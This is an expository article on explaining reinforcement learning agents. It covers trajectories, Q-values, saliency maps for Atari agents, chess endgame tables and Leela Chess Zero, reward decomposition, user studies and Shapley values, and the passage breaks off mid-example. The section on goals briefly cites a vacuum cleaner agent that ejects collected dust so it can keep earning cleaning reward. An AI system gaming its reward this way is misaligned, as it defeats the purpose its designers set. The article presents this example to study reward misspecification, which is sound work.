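# Explaining reinforcement learning agents through trajectories, value estimates and training history

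## What a reinforcement learning agent is and what it leaves on record

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. The agent receives a reward, a number that rates what has just happened, rather than a list of correct actions, and training changes the agent to increase its total reward. Researchers have used this method to build programs that play Go, Dota and Atari games, and to control robots. Many of these agents choose their actions with a neural network, and inspecting the network reveals only numerical weights. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning look for ways to explain why such agents act as they do in terms people can understand.

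### Once round the loop

A cleaning robot on a floor of six squares, in two rows of three, is enough to define the basic terms. The robot starts at the bottom left, its charger is at the bottom right, and a puddle fills the square between them. Reaching the charger earns a reward of 10 and ends the run, moving into the puddle earns a reward of −4, and every other move earns 0.

At each time step, the agent receives the current *state*, here just the square the robot stands on, and chooses an *action* (up, down, left or right). The environment then returns a reward and the next state. The states, actions, rewards and rules for moving from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of such a task.

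An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and it may involve chance. Suppose that this robot goes up from the starting square with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and that from anywhere else it takes the shortest dry route to the charger. A *trajectory* is the record of the states, actions and rewards that result. The most common one here is (start, up, 0), (top left, right, 0), (top middle, right, 0), (top right, down, 10). A complete run like this is an *episode*. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on key concepts in reinforcement learning, treats "trajectory", "episode" and "rollout" as synonyms, but it helps to keep *rollout* for a trajectory generated by running a policy in the environment or in a simulator.

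The *return* from time step t is the sum of the rewards from then on, usually with a discount on the later ones:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for the action at step t. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. With γ = 0.9, the dry route has a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, because the reward of 10 comes on the fourth move. The wet route takes two moves and has a return of −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5.

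A value is an expected return, the average over whatever chance may bring. The *state value* V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy chooses every action. The *Q-value* fixes the first action as well:

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a, and the policy chooses every later action]

E stands for the average. The first action need not be one the policy would ever take, so Q-values can be used to compare the action an agent took with the alternatives. On the starting square, the Q-value is 7.29 for going up and 5 for going right. The state value is the average of the two, weighted by the policy's probability of taking each action: 0.8 × 7.29 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.83. Subtracting it from a Q-value gives the *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Going up has an advantage of 0.46 and going right has one of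 −1.83.

These numbers are exact only because the whole floor is in view. An agent has to estimate them from experience. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps an estimate for every state and action and corrects it after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In this rule s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions available there, and α is the learning rate. If α is 0.5, every estimate starts at zero, and the robot always takes the dry route, the first trip changes only the estimate for the last move, which rises from 0 to 5. On the second trip, the estimate for the move before it rises to 2.25. The estimate for going up from the starting square stays at zero for three trips and reaches 0.46 on the fourth. Its true value is 7.29, since Q-learning estimates values under the best policy, which also takes the dry route. A *value estimate* is a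 learned prediction. It can be badly wrong even when the robot moves correctly, and any explanation that quotes it will contain the same error.

A table works for six squares, but a game screen has far too many possible states, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sorts the algorithms into value-based, policy-based and model-based ones. A value-based agent learns Q-values and takes the action with the highest one. A policy-based agent learns the policy directly, often with the help of a *critic*, a network that estimates values during training. A model-based agent learns or receives a model of how the environment responds. The difference matters for explanation because an agent that learned without Q-values or a critic has no value estimates to inspect.

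A critic can share most of its network with the policy. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari video games using a network with one output for each possible action and one more for the state value. The action outputs, called the actor, determine what the agent does. The value output, the critic, is used in training, and the agent can act without it. The researchers also saved copies of the network during training. Each copy, called a *checkpoint*, is a working policy that can be loaded to run the agent as it was at that stage of training.

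### From explaining a classifier to explaining an agent

Explainable reinforcement learning took many of its first tools from work on classifiers, networks that assign labels to inputs such as photographs. Researchers usually ask which parts of a particular input affected a classifier's output. For example, if a network returns +1 when a picture contains a robin and −1 when it does not, hiding the robin should change the output, but hiding a patch of sky should not. Researchers call an explanation of a single prediction *local* and an explanation of the whole model *global*.

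There are two common ways to find the parts of an input that matter. One computes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes by a tiny amount. This takes little compute and has a clear mathematical meaning, but the pixel changes it considers may not correspond to any picture a person would ever see. The other alters a region and measures how the output changes. It is difficult to remove information this way without adding some. For example, a gray square over part of the picture might make a classifier more confident that the picture shows an elephant. Both methods produce a *saliency map*, a picture that marks the parts of the input with the most effect on the output.

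A policy that chooses among a few actions has the same form as a classifier. An image goes in, and a probability for each action comes out. Greydanus and colleagues therefore blurred a small region of the game screen, ran the network again and compared the scores it computes for the actions just before turning them into probabilities. Writing u for the list of scores, I for the original screen and I′ for the blurred one, the saliency of the region is

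S = ½‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

If blurring the ball lowers the score for "up" from 3 to 1 and leaves the other scores alone, the ball's position gets a saliency of ½ × 2² = 2. Repeating this every five pixels fills in the map. Using the critic's output instead of the action scores gives a second map, which shows what affects the value estimate. The two maps can differ a good deal. In Breakout, where the player knocks down a wall with a ball, the trained actor's map centred on the ball and paddle, while the critic's map highlighted the upper left corner, where the agent dug a tunnel through the wall to score from behind it.

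The best-known example is from Pong. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. The maps showed that as the ball approached, blurring the agent's own paddle changed the action scores, but blurring almost anything else, including the ball, hardly did. Greydanus and colleagues had thought, from watching the agent play, that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. After seeing the maps, they concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that works because the ball and opponent behave predictably, and that it had overfitted to this opponent.

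That may be right, but the saliency map alone does not establish it. The blur affects only the current frame, and the network has a memory of earlier frames, so the ball's position could still influence the action scores through that memory. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters and ran preliminary experiments on it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) directly tested the general practice of inferring strategies from saliency maps.

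*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) points out that each output of a Q-network combines how good the state is with how good the action is. This creates a difficulty that a robin classifier does not have. Suppose the input of the robot on its six squares included the size of the reward at the charger, and somebody halved it from 10 to 5. The Q-value of going up would fall from 7.29 to 3.65 and that of going right from 5 to 0.5. Both values change a lot, so a saliency map of either one would correctly mark the charger's reward as very important to that value. But the robot would go up in both cases, so the map would be misleading as an explanation of its choice.

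### What an explanation is of, and what it is made from

The field is no longer small. The systematic review *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)* covers ten earlier reviews and 189 studies from five years. The reviewers have not agreed on one way to categorize the research.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) adapt a psychological model of the causes people name when they explain behaviour. Their full framework includes an agent's goals, its changing internal priorities and the expectations of others. They find that most existing methods need only a short chain from perception to action to outcome, so they divide the literature into work that explains what the agent perceived, which is largely classifier explanation, and work that explains why it acted.

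A year later, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) proposed three categories. "Feature importance" covers the features of the current state that led to a single action. "Learning process and MDP" covers the past experiences or parts of the task, such as its reward, that led to the present behaviour. "Policy-level" work describes what the agent does over the long run.

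The newest and largest of these surveys, also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), reviews more than 250 papers and examines what each method explains and how. A method can explain a whole policy, one sequence of interactions or one action. Saulières counts 176 works on policies, 90 on actions and only 13 on sequences, and suspects that this reflects the influence of research on classifiers, where nearly every method explains either one decision or the whole model. Classifiers have no intermediate level comparable to an agent's episodes.

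The schemes classify some methods differently. Some researchers train a decision tree, a readable chain of yes-or-no tests, to imitate a network's policy. Milani and colleagues classify this as feature importance, because the tree shows which features lead to an action. Saulières classifies it under policies, because the tree is itself a readable policy. Other researchers split a Q-value into parts, one for each kind of reward. Milani and colleagues place this under the learning process and the MDP, whereas Saulières treats it as explaining an action by its expected outcome. Neither scheme is wrong, because each uses a single label for a method that has two aspects.

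*BXRL* (2026) distinguishes the *explanation target*, which is what someone wants explained, from the *explanation source*, which is the information used to explain it. The target may be an action ("In episode 137, timestep 82, why did the agent choose action a?"), a policy ("What is the agent's general decision-making process?") or the course of learning itself. One method discussed in the paper explains an action (the target) by telling a user which larger behaviour it belongs to (the source).

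One target can have several sources. For example, the robot's first move, up, can be explained in three ways. The Q-values explain it by prediction, with 7.29 for up against 5. A rollout explains it by demonstration, if someone forces the robot to move right first and watches it get wet. The training history explains it by origin, through the trips that raised the estimate for "up" above zero. Each explanation can fail independently of the others, since the estimate may be wrong, the simulator may differ from the real floor, and the training log may be incomplete.

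An agent's decisions are also traced to its training history differently from a classifier's. In supervised learning, data attribution traces an output to individual training examples that are independent of one another. An agent's decision, according to *TREX* (2026), typically results from a sequence of past experiences, so researchers usually work with trajectories instead of separate data points. The robot needed four trips before its first move had any estimated value, and no single move from those trips would have been enough to produce that estimate.

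Not all of the following is available for every agent. Checkpoints exist only if someone saved them, and rerunning a policy requires an environment or a simulator.

| What the agent leaves on record | Question it helps to answer | On the six squares |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | What did the agent do, and which steps decided the result? | Up, right, right, down, with the only reward on the last move |
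| Value estimates | What return did the agent predict for this action and for the others? | After full training, 7.29 for up and 5 for right |
| A policy that can be rerun | What would have happened after a different action? | Force the first move to the right, and the return is 5 |
| Checkpoints | When in training did a behaviour or a prediction appear? | The copy from the third trip still values "up" at 0, the copy from the fourth at 0.46 |
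| Training data | Which past experiences produced this behaviour or prediction? | Delete any one of the first four trips, and the 0.46 goes back to 0 |

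## What time adds and what the lack of correct answers adds

The cleaning robot differs from a robin classifier in two ways. Its moves change what it sees next, while a classifier's answer about one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. It also learned only from rewards, while a classifier is given the right answer for every training picture. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) describes both as features of one kind of learning, but either can occur without the other, and they call for different explanations.

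### Four ways to learn

| Case | Do outputs change later inputs? | Does training supply correct answers? | What an explanation can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | No | Yes | Parts of the input, training examples |
| Contextual bandit | No | No | Parts of the input, the predicted reward of each option, estimates of what another policy would have earned |
| Imitation of a demonstrator | Yes | Yes | Parts of the input, demonstrations, rollouts |
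| Reinforcement learning | Yes | No | Parts of the input, rollouts, predicted returns, the experience the agent gathered |

A contextual bandit is a program that makes one-off choices, such as which of two headlines to show a visitor to a news site, and receives the reward only for the option it chose. The "context" is the information it has about the visitor. Such programs typically combine a model that predicts rewards with a policy that determines when to experiment, according to *Designing an Interpretable Interface for Contextual Bandits* (2024). An explanation can therefore already mention consequences, for example, that the site showed headline B because the model predicted more clicks for it. But it can't mention consequences beyond the click. As *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) points out, a bandit has actions, rewards and a policy but leaves out control feedback, the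 effect of an action on later situations.

A bandit's log can also be used to estimate how a policy that nobody ran would have performed. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) says each record holds the observation, the action, the reward and the probability with which the policy chose that action. Suppose the site had 1,000 visitors, showed each of them headline B with probability 0.2, and got 60 clicks on it. Each click counts 1/0.2 = 5 times, so showing B to everybody would have produced about 60 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.3 clicks per visitor. In a sequence of choices, these weights multiply. Ten such choices in a row would have a weight of 5¹⁰, almost ten million, and hardly any log would contain that trajectory. A simulator, where one exists, avoids this problem.

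An imitator learns from a demonstrator's record of states and actions. It has correct answers in the classifier's sense, though they are only as good as the demonstrator. Its actions change what comes next, so someone can run it forward to see where an action leads, but it may have no value estimates. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), a network learned to play a board game by imitating a slower program that searches ahead through possible moves. This gave it a policy but no way to predict results. The researchers could have estimated values from games played by the slow program, but they judged that this would take more than 100,000 independent samples, far too many to generate. They used games played by the fast imitator instead. An explanation that quoted the resulting values would describe how the imitator's games turn out, which may differ from how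 the slow program's games do.

In reinforcement learning, the agent isn't told the correct action, as in a bandit problem, and its actions affect its later inputs, as in imitation learning. The prediction to explain is of the whole return, which depends on what the agent does later.

### A heartbeat and an endgame

Explaining a model that processes data over time differs from explaining an image classifier only if the model's outputs affect its later inputs. A network that labels each second of a heart recording as normal or abnormal can be explained like an image classifier, because its label for one second does not change the next heartbeat. A saliency map could mark the moments that affected a label, but changing the label would not create a different future to simulate. If a pacemaker fired whenever the network returned "abnormal", the same network would be part of a policy, and people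 could sensibly ask what its labels had caused.

Chess endgames, a sequential task with known correct answers, test the other column. For positions with up to seven pieces, programs have worked backwards from checkmate and stored the outcome of every position in tables. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) describes the three possible values of a position under best play: a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. The tables also give the moves that preserve that outcome.

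A program that learns by playing against itself still belongs in the last row, because it chooses its moves during training without the key, which only the researcher has. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used the key to grade Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained by self-play. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so a position can have several correct moves. In 1,579,833 positions with a queen against a rook, the first choice of a strong version's policy network was a mistake 4,011 times. A search of 400 simulations before each move reduced the mistakes to 46. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested a later version on endgames with up to five pieces. Without search, it made mistakes in 1.32% of winning positions and 1.07% of drawn ones.

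A network trained directly on the tables would learn by imitation from a perfect demonstrator. The four cases are therefore ways of learning, and the same game can appear in more than one row.

### Three things that can be missing

A common complaint about explaining agents is that there is no ground truth, which can mean the correct action, the true value or the correct explanation.

Training gives a supervised learner the correct action, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but does not give it to a reinforcement learning agent. Someone who solves the whole task can still work out the correct action afterwards, as with the six squares or the endgame tables.

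The *true value* is an average over possible futures, and no one observes all of them. Rollouts can estimate it. The estimator, which *Advantage-Guided Gate* (2026) applies to chains of reasoning steps, is a plain average over m rollouts that start with action a in state s:

Q̂ₘ(s, a) = (1/m) × (G⁽¹⁾ + G⁽²⁾ + … + G⁽ᵐ⁾)

Each G is the return of one rollout, and the average approaches the true Q-value as the number of rollouts, m, grows. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the rollouts are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error of ε or more to at most 2e^(−2mε²). By this bound, 185 rollouts are enough to be within 0.1 of the true value with 95% probability, and 738 are enough to be within 0.05. *High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions* (2018) uses rollouts from a sample of states to bound the error of a whole value function. Both methods assume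 a simulator that behaves like the real environment.

A single game is far too few to judge whether an agent's estimated chance of winning was correct. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) describes the one game that the Go program AlphaGo lost to the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. At move 79 AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at 70%, but by move 141 the estimate had fallen below 20% and the program resigned. Towers treats the 70% estimate as a delusion. It may have been one, but the defeat alone does not prove it, because a player with a 70% chance of winning still loses three times in ten.

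*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) uses a check that takes less compute because it needs no rollouts. It compares Leela's evaluations before and after forced moves, where the player has only one legal option. Such a move cannot change the value of the game, so if the two evaluations differ greatly, at least one must be wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

A true value also depends on the policy being followed, so anyone who calls a value estimate wrong has to say which policy it was supposed to describe. The endgame tables assume perfect play by both sides, while self-play trains a network to predict how games between copies of itself end. In one position that Haque and colleagues examined, Leela's value estimate was 0.91 for a king move that only draws and 0.85 for one that wins. Leela kept choosing the drawing move until the search reached about 12,000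 simulations. This ranking is wrong according to the tables, but it might be less wrong as a forecast of self-play if copies of Leela often lose that drawn position.

The *correct explanation* can be missing even when the move and the value are both certain. A table entry such as "wins in 23 moves" gives a player nothing to apply to the next position. In *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, Sadikov and Bratko (2006) used the tables to divide an endgame automatically into stages, each with its own objective, looking for strategies that give people insight and win reliably, even if slowly. The tables can confirm that such a strategy wins, but not that its stages are the right way to understand the endgame, since another division might work just as well.

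Researchers who study classifiers also have no correct explanations to compare theirs with. The label "robin" gives the right answer for an image, but it doesn't show whether the network used the bird or the branch it was sitting on. In reinforcement learning, researchers also lack the correct answers that they could otherwise use as a partial check. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) finds that the field still lacks systematic, user-independent criteria for how explainable a policy is.

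### Whether a justification has to mention the future

The case for giving agents their own kind of explanation comes down to a short argument:

1. Training supplies no list of correct actions.
2. An action is good only through the rewards that follow it under some policy.
3. So a justification of an action must cite its expected consequences.

The first premise rules out an appeal to authority. Someone can justify an imitator's move by pointing out that the expert made the same move in the same position, but nobody can do this for an agent that had only a reward to learn from. Designers can also add a fixed rule, such as "never enter the puddle", which then serves as the justification, so the argument covers only what they left to the reward.

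The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is close to the definition of a Q-value. The robot's value of 7.29 for going up comes entirely from the three moves that follow. If the robot always came straight back down and went up again, going up would be worth 0 and going right, at 5, would be the better move. The premise holds even where an answer key exists. Endgame tables list a move as correct because of the outcome it preserves, so its correctness still depends on its consequences, even if someone looking up the move doesn't see them.

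One objection is that many good explanations never mention consequences. Saliency maps and circuit analysis, which traces the components inside a network that computed an action, can both be accurate and complete on their own terms without describing the future. But Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, criticize saliency maps for considering only the current state and leaving out the agent's plan and goal.

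The usual reply is that these methods explain why an action is good for the task, not how the network arrived at it. This saves the argument but limits what it can show, because if the two explanations are separate, an excellent justification may have nothing to do with what happened inside the network.

An agent trained to maximise total reward doesn't necessarily consider the future when it chooses an action. Towers argues that it must do so implicitly, but training can reward an action for its consequences and still produce a network that maps images directly to actions without predicting what follows. The only way to tell whether a particular network contains predictions that affect its choices is to examine it.

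Leela, like the Atari agents, has separate outputs for the policy and the value, and the two can disagree. In one position that Haque and colleagues describe, moving the queen to g1 wins and moving it to a1 only draws. The policy output gave the drawing move a probability of 10.7% and the winning move 9.7%, but the value output rated the position after the winning move at 0.35 and the position after the drawing move at 0.01. With search, Leela soon settled on the winning move, and the value estimates help to explain that choice. Without search, it would have followed its policy and played the drawing move. It would then be false to say that Leela played a1 because it predicted a better result, since its value output rated the position after g1 higher.

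### Goals, expectations and self-made experience

An agent's designers specify a reward but not how the agent should behave, so people have at least three more things to ask about than they do with a classifier.

One is the *goal*. An agent can collect reward in ways its designers never wanted. Gajcin and Dusparic mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can keep cleaning. An agent's behaviour also often leaves its goal uncertain. Suppose somebody watches a fully trained cleaning robot go up, along the dry route, and knows everything about the task except the penalty for the puddle. The wet route is worth 9 minus the penalty, and the dry route is worth 7.29. The robot's choice shows only that the penalty is at least 1.71, because the robot would take the same route whether the penalty was 4 or 400.

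When a classifier is 90% confident that an image shows a robin, a label can show whether it was right. An agent's value estimate predicts how well it will do, which depends partly on its own future actions, so the first thing to explain may be why the estimate was so high. Calculating exact values usually takes too much computation, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) names three sources of error in learned estimates: a model that cannot represent the true values, imperfect optimisation and too few samples.

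The third is the *experience* the agent gathered for itself. People choose a classifier's training set, but an agent's actions determine which states it visits and therefore what it can learn. For example, the robot that always followed the dry route while it learned has an estimate for going up that approaches 7.29. Its estimate for going right stays at its starting value of zero because it never tried going right, although the true value is 5. Someone explaining why the robot prefers up could quote the two estimates, 7.29 and 0, and make the puddle look far worse than it is.

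Human experts can't supply the missing correct answers either. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself without human supervision, and Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) found signs that it may contain chess knowledge that people don't have. A grandmaster could therefore give sound reasons for a move that don't explain why AlphaZero chose it.

Bandits raise all three questions in a simpler form, since a bandit has a reward to maximise, predicts that reward and learns only about the options it has tried. The questions arise because the agent learns without being given correct answers. Time makes them harder, because one early choice can keep an agent away from a whole region of the task and because, as Dazeley and colleagues note, the reward may arrive only after many actions.

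### One move, three true explanations

Towers lists five features of reinforcement learning that explanation methods for supervised learning do not address:

- Agents make decisions in sequence, so an explanation can concern the future effects of an action.
- Those effects extend over different time scales, and an explanation has to stop somewhere.
- Other agents may cooperate or compete, and their likely behaviour can be part of the reason for an action.
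- Agents often see only part of their environment, and what they can see changes over time.
- Evaluation is harder, because there is no single true output for people to reproduce with the help of an explanation.

Only some of these come from the two properties that separate the robot from the classifier. Sequence and time scale matter because actions change later inputs. The difficulty of evaluation comes mostly from the lack of correct answers, although Towers attributes it to time. Other agents and hidden information complicate only some tasks, and the cleaning robot's task has neither. Towers observes that the multi-agent problem now also arises outside reinforcement learning, in systems built from several language models.

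Time scale is the most awkward of the five, because more information does not remove the difficulty. Towers imagines a chess move with three explanations: it captures a rook, it removes the enemy king's defender so that an attack can follow, and it helps to prepare checkmate and win the game. All three can be true at once, and they differ only in how far into the future they extend.

The discount factor limits how far ahead an explanation should extend, but it gives no reason to prefer three steps to ten. With γ = 0.9, a reward 20 steps away counts for 12% of its undiscounted value, so an explanation that depends on a modest reward 100 steps away is probably wrong about what drives the agent's value estimate.

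The argument about consequences also doesn't determine which consequence an explanation should name. If only the result of the game earns a reward, as in ordinary self-play training, capturing a rook earns nothing in itself. "It captures a rook" justifies the move only to somebody who already knows that an extra rook usually wins. "It helps to win the game" names what is rewarded, but it is true of almost every good move. Towers accepts that no explanation is ideal for every agent, situation and user, and this trade-off is one reason. The same trade-off applies to the robot on its six squares. "To reach the charger" names the most distant consequence but cannot explain why the robot went up instead of right, since both routes end at the charger. "To stay out of the puddle" explains that choice but names a consequence only one move ahead.

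## Value estimates divided by source of reward and by feature

The cleaning robot goes up because its Q-value for going up is 7.29, compared with 5 for going right. Splitting each Q-value by source of reward helps explain why they differ. Going up is worth 7.29 from the charger and 0 from the puddle. Going right is worth 9 from the charger, because the wet route is shorter, and −4 from the puddle. So the robot gives up 1.71 of the charger's reward to avoid a penalty of 4.

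### One Q-value for each type of reward

Reward decomposition builds this split into the agent. Researchers first used it to speed up learning, and Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, turned it into a method of explanation. The designer lists the types of reward, the environment reports each type separately, and the agent learns one Q-value for each type c. It still chooses the action with the highest total:

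Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over all reward types c

Suppose a delivery vehicle has a choice between two actions and three types of reward.

| | Fuel | Safety | Goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | −2 | −1 | +9 | 6 |
| Action B | 0 | −6 | +10 | 4 |
| A minus B | −2 | +5 | −1 | +2 |

The vehicle takes action A. The bottom row, which Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation, shows that only safety favours A over B. Someone who saw only the row for A might think the goal was the reason, since its goal component, 9, is by far the largest, but B would bring even more of the goal reward.

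Three differences are easy to read, but some agents have many more types of reward, and OpenAI's Dota agent had over ten. For such cases, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. To find it, they add up the chosen action's advantages, largest first, until the sum exceeds its total disadvantage, which here is 2 + 1 = 3. Safety alone is enough, because its advantage is 5.

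The explanation also includes the disadvantages that make all of those advantages necessary. To find them, one removes the smallest advantage from the set and looks for the fewest disadvantages that outweigh the remaining advantages. Here safety is the only advantage in the set, so removing it leaves none. A single disadvantage is then enough, and the rule picks the larger one, fuel. The resulting explanation is that A's advantage in safety outweighs its disadvantages, the larger of which is fuel.

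"Sufficient" refers only to arithmetic on the agent's own estimates. If B's true safety value were −3 rather than the estimated −6, B would be the better action, with a total of 7, but the explanation would still correctly describe why the vehicle chose A.

### Components have to describe the same policy

The components add up to a meaningful total only if they all predict the results of the same later actions. Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), a method designed to speed up learning, does not meet this condition. It trains each component by ordinary Q-learning, as if the agent would later take whatever actions were best for that one type of reward.

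Juozapaitis and colleagues tested HRA in Cliffworld, a grid with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs that is small enough to calculate the true components. In the square just below a treasure, the HRA agent repeatedly walked into a wall until the episode ended, instead of stepping up to collect the treasure. The components showed why. The treasure component predicted that the agent would collect the treasure later, while the gold component predicted that it would first fetch some gold from among the cliffs. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode and lost the predicted gold, so walking into the wall always had the higher total, even though the agent never went on to collect either.

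SARSA, another standard algorithm, learns the value of the policy the agent follows during training, including the random moves it makes to explore. Designers usually switch those moves off afterwards, but the estimates still allow for them. The fix that Juozapaitis and colleagues adopt is to find the action a⁺ with the highest total in the next state and use it to update every component:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α[r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a)]

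They prove that each component converges to its true value under the best policy when the values are stored in a table and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold. The proof does not extend to neural networks, though in Cliffworld the network version came very close to the true components and HRA did not.

The split also helped the researchers find problems in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a rocket. Agents trained with the new method landed safely, but their choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, such as rewards for slowing down and approaching the pad. The penalty for crashing had little effect on their choices, even close to the ground. With HRA, some components predicted large positive returns from reward types that could only be negative. The researchers could tell that these estimates were wrong without knowing the true values,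 and they traced the error to the numerical optimiser used in training.

### What people learned from reward bars

Unlike those case studies by experts, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game, choosing each time which of four areas of the map to attack. A control group saw only the moves and the score. The other groups also saw bars for six types of reward, saliency maps, or both. Participants predicted each move before they saw it, and at the end described how the agent made its decisions.

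Only the group with both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). The bars also made a significant difference when the researchers compared everyone who had seen them with everyone who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

Better descriptions did not lead to better predictions. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved with practice. On three of the decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

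The bars did reveal a flaw in the agent. Its estimates included heavy penalties for damaging friendly units, even after many attacks on enemies. The researchers traced this "paranoia" to SARSA, whose estimates reflected the agent's occasional random hits on its own side during training. The eight participants who noticed the problem had all seen the bars.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) combines the bars with a policy summary, a small selection of moments in which the choice of action matters most. The analysis included 127 participants for a driving task and 159 for Pacman, after excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too fast. Participants saw either the summary or randomly sampled moments, with or without bars, and judged which of two rewards an agent prioritized,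 such as speeding up or keeping to the right-hand lane.

The bars improved accuracy in both tasks. The summary helped only in Pacman, and adding it to the bars did not significantly improve accuracy overall. The combination may help when an agent's priorities are close. For a driving agent that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, the success rate was 55% with the summary and bars together and 44% with bars on sampled moments, but the confidence intervals overlap. Participants who saw bars were right more often than those who watched videos, but were no more confident in their answers.

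There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well, since they display almost exactly what participants had to identify. In Pacman, the researchers had also worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, the same kind of number that the bars display. Second, these agents used HRA, and their bars show the numbers that the agent adds up to choose an action, which may be poor forecasts of the rewards it will collect.

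### Predictors trained beside the agent

Reward decomposition usually means training an agent with separate components from the start. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent as it is and train extra networks, called influence predictors, on the experience it gathers. There is one for each source of reward, and it learns by the rule

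U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

Because the rule uses the size of the reward and ignores its sign, a dangerous object and a goal both have a positive influence on the squares around them. When a user asks why the agent did not take another action, the program simulates the agent's route and the alternative, and compares each source's average influence along the two routes. It then fills in a sentence saying, for example, that the other route passes dangerous blue obstacles.

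In the experiment, 81 people predicted whether an agent in a small grid would go up or down. The program set which objects were dangerous after each participant's first guess, which made every first guess wrong. Participants then saw one kind of explanation, or none, and made two more predictions.

| Explanation | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 18 of 21 |
| Average Q-values of the two routes | 14 of 21 |
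| Heatmap of values | 12 of 19 |
| None | 11 of 20 |

Only the difference from no explanation was statistically significant. The experiential explanations also named the dangerous objects, while the Q-value explanations gave two averages such as 9.84 and 9.66. The benefit may therefore come from naming the source of the reward, which a decomposed Q-value would also do.

The maximum in the rule assumes that the agent will later seek out the source, even if the source is a penalty, so an influence isn't a forecast of what the agent will receive from that source. On the six squares, with γ = 0.9, the puddle would have an influence of 21.05 on going right and 17.05 on going up, because a robot seeking penalties could step in and out of the puddle forever. The trained robot goes up and never enters the puddle.

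Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked the predictors against the agent's behaviour. They subtracted each action's negative influences from its positive ones, and the action with the highest result matched the agent's choice 72% of the time. A classifier trained on the influences reached 76%. Agreement was higher, at 83%, in states where at least one influence was strong. The different discount factors, 0.5 for the predictors and 0.99 for the agent, may explain some of the mismatches. A reward ten steps further away keeps 90% of its value for the agent but 0.1% for the predictors.

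### Dividing credit among features

A Q-value for one type of reward is still a single number. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that it does not show which parts of the state it depends on. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it, can also divide a number among features.

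The idea is to reveal the features one at a time and record how much each one changes the result. Since the order matters, a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(earlier features and i) − v(earlier features)]

Here v is the result when only the listed features are known. The Shapley values always add up to v with all features known minus v with none known.

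The person asking chooses which result to explain. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Beechey, Smith and Şimşek distinguish the action an agent chooses, the return it achieves and the return that a value function predicts. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), they develop all three into one framework and illustrate it with a car that follows road signs.

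At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, though left and right lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second, the sign points left and gives 2 miles, and a right turn takes the car off the map. Each move gives a reward of -1 and arriving adds 10, without discounting, so the car's return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

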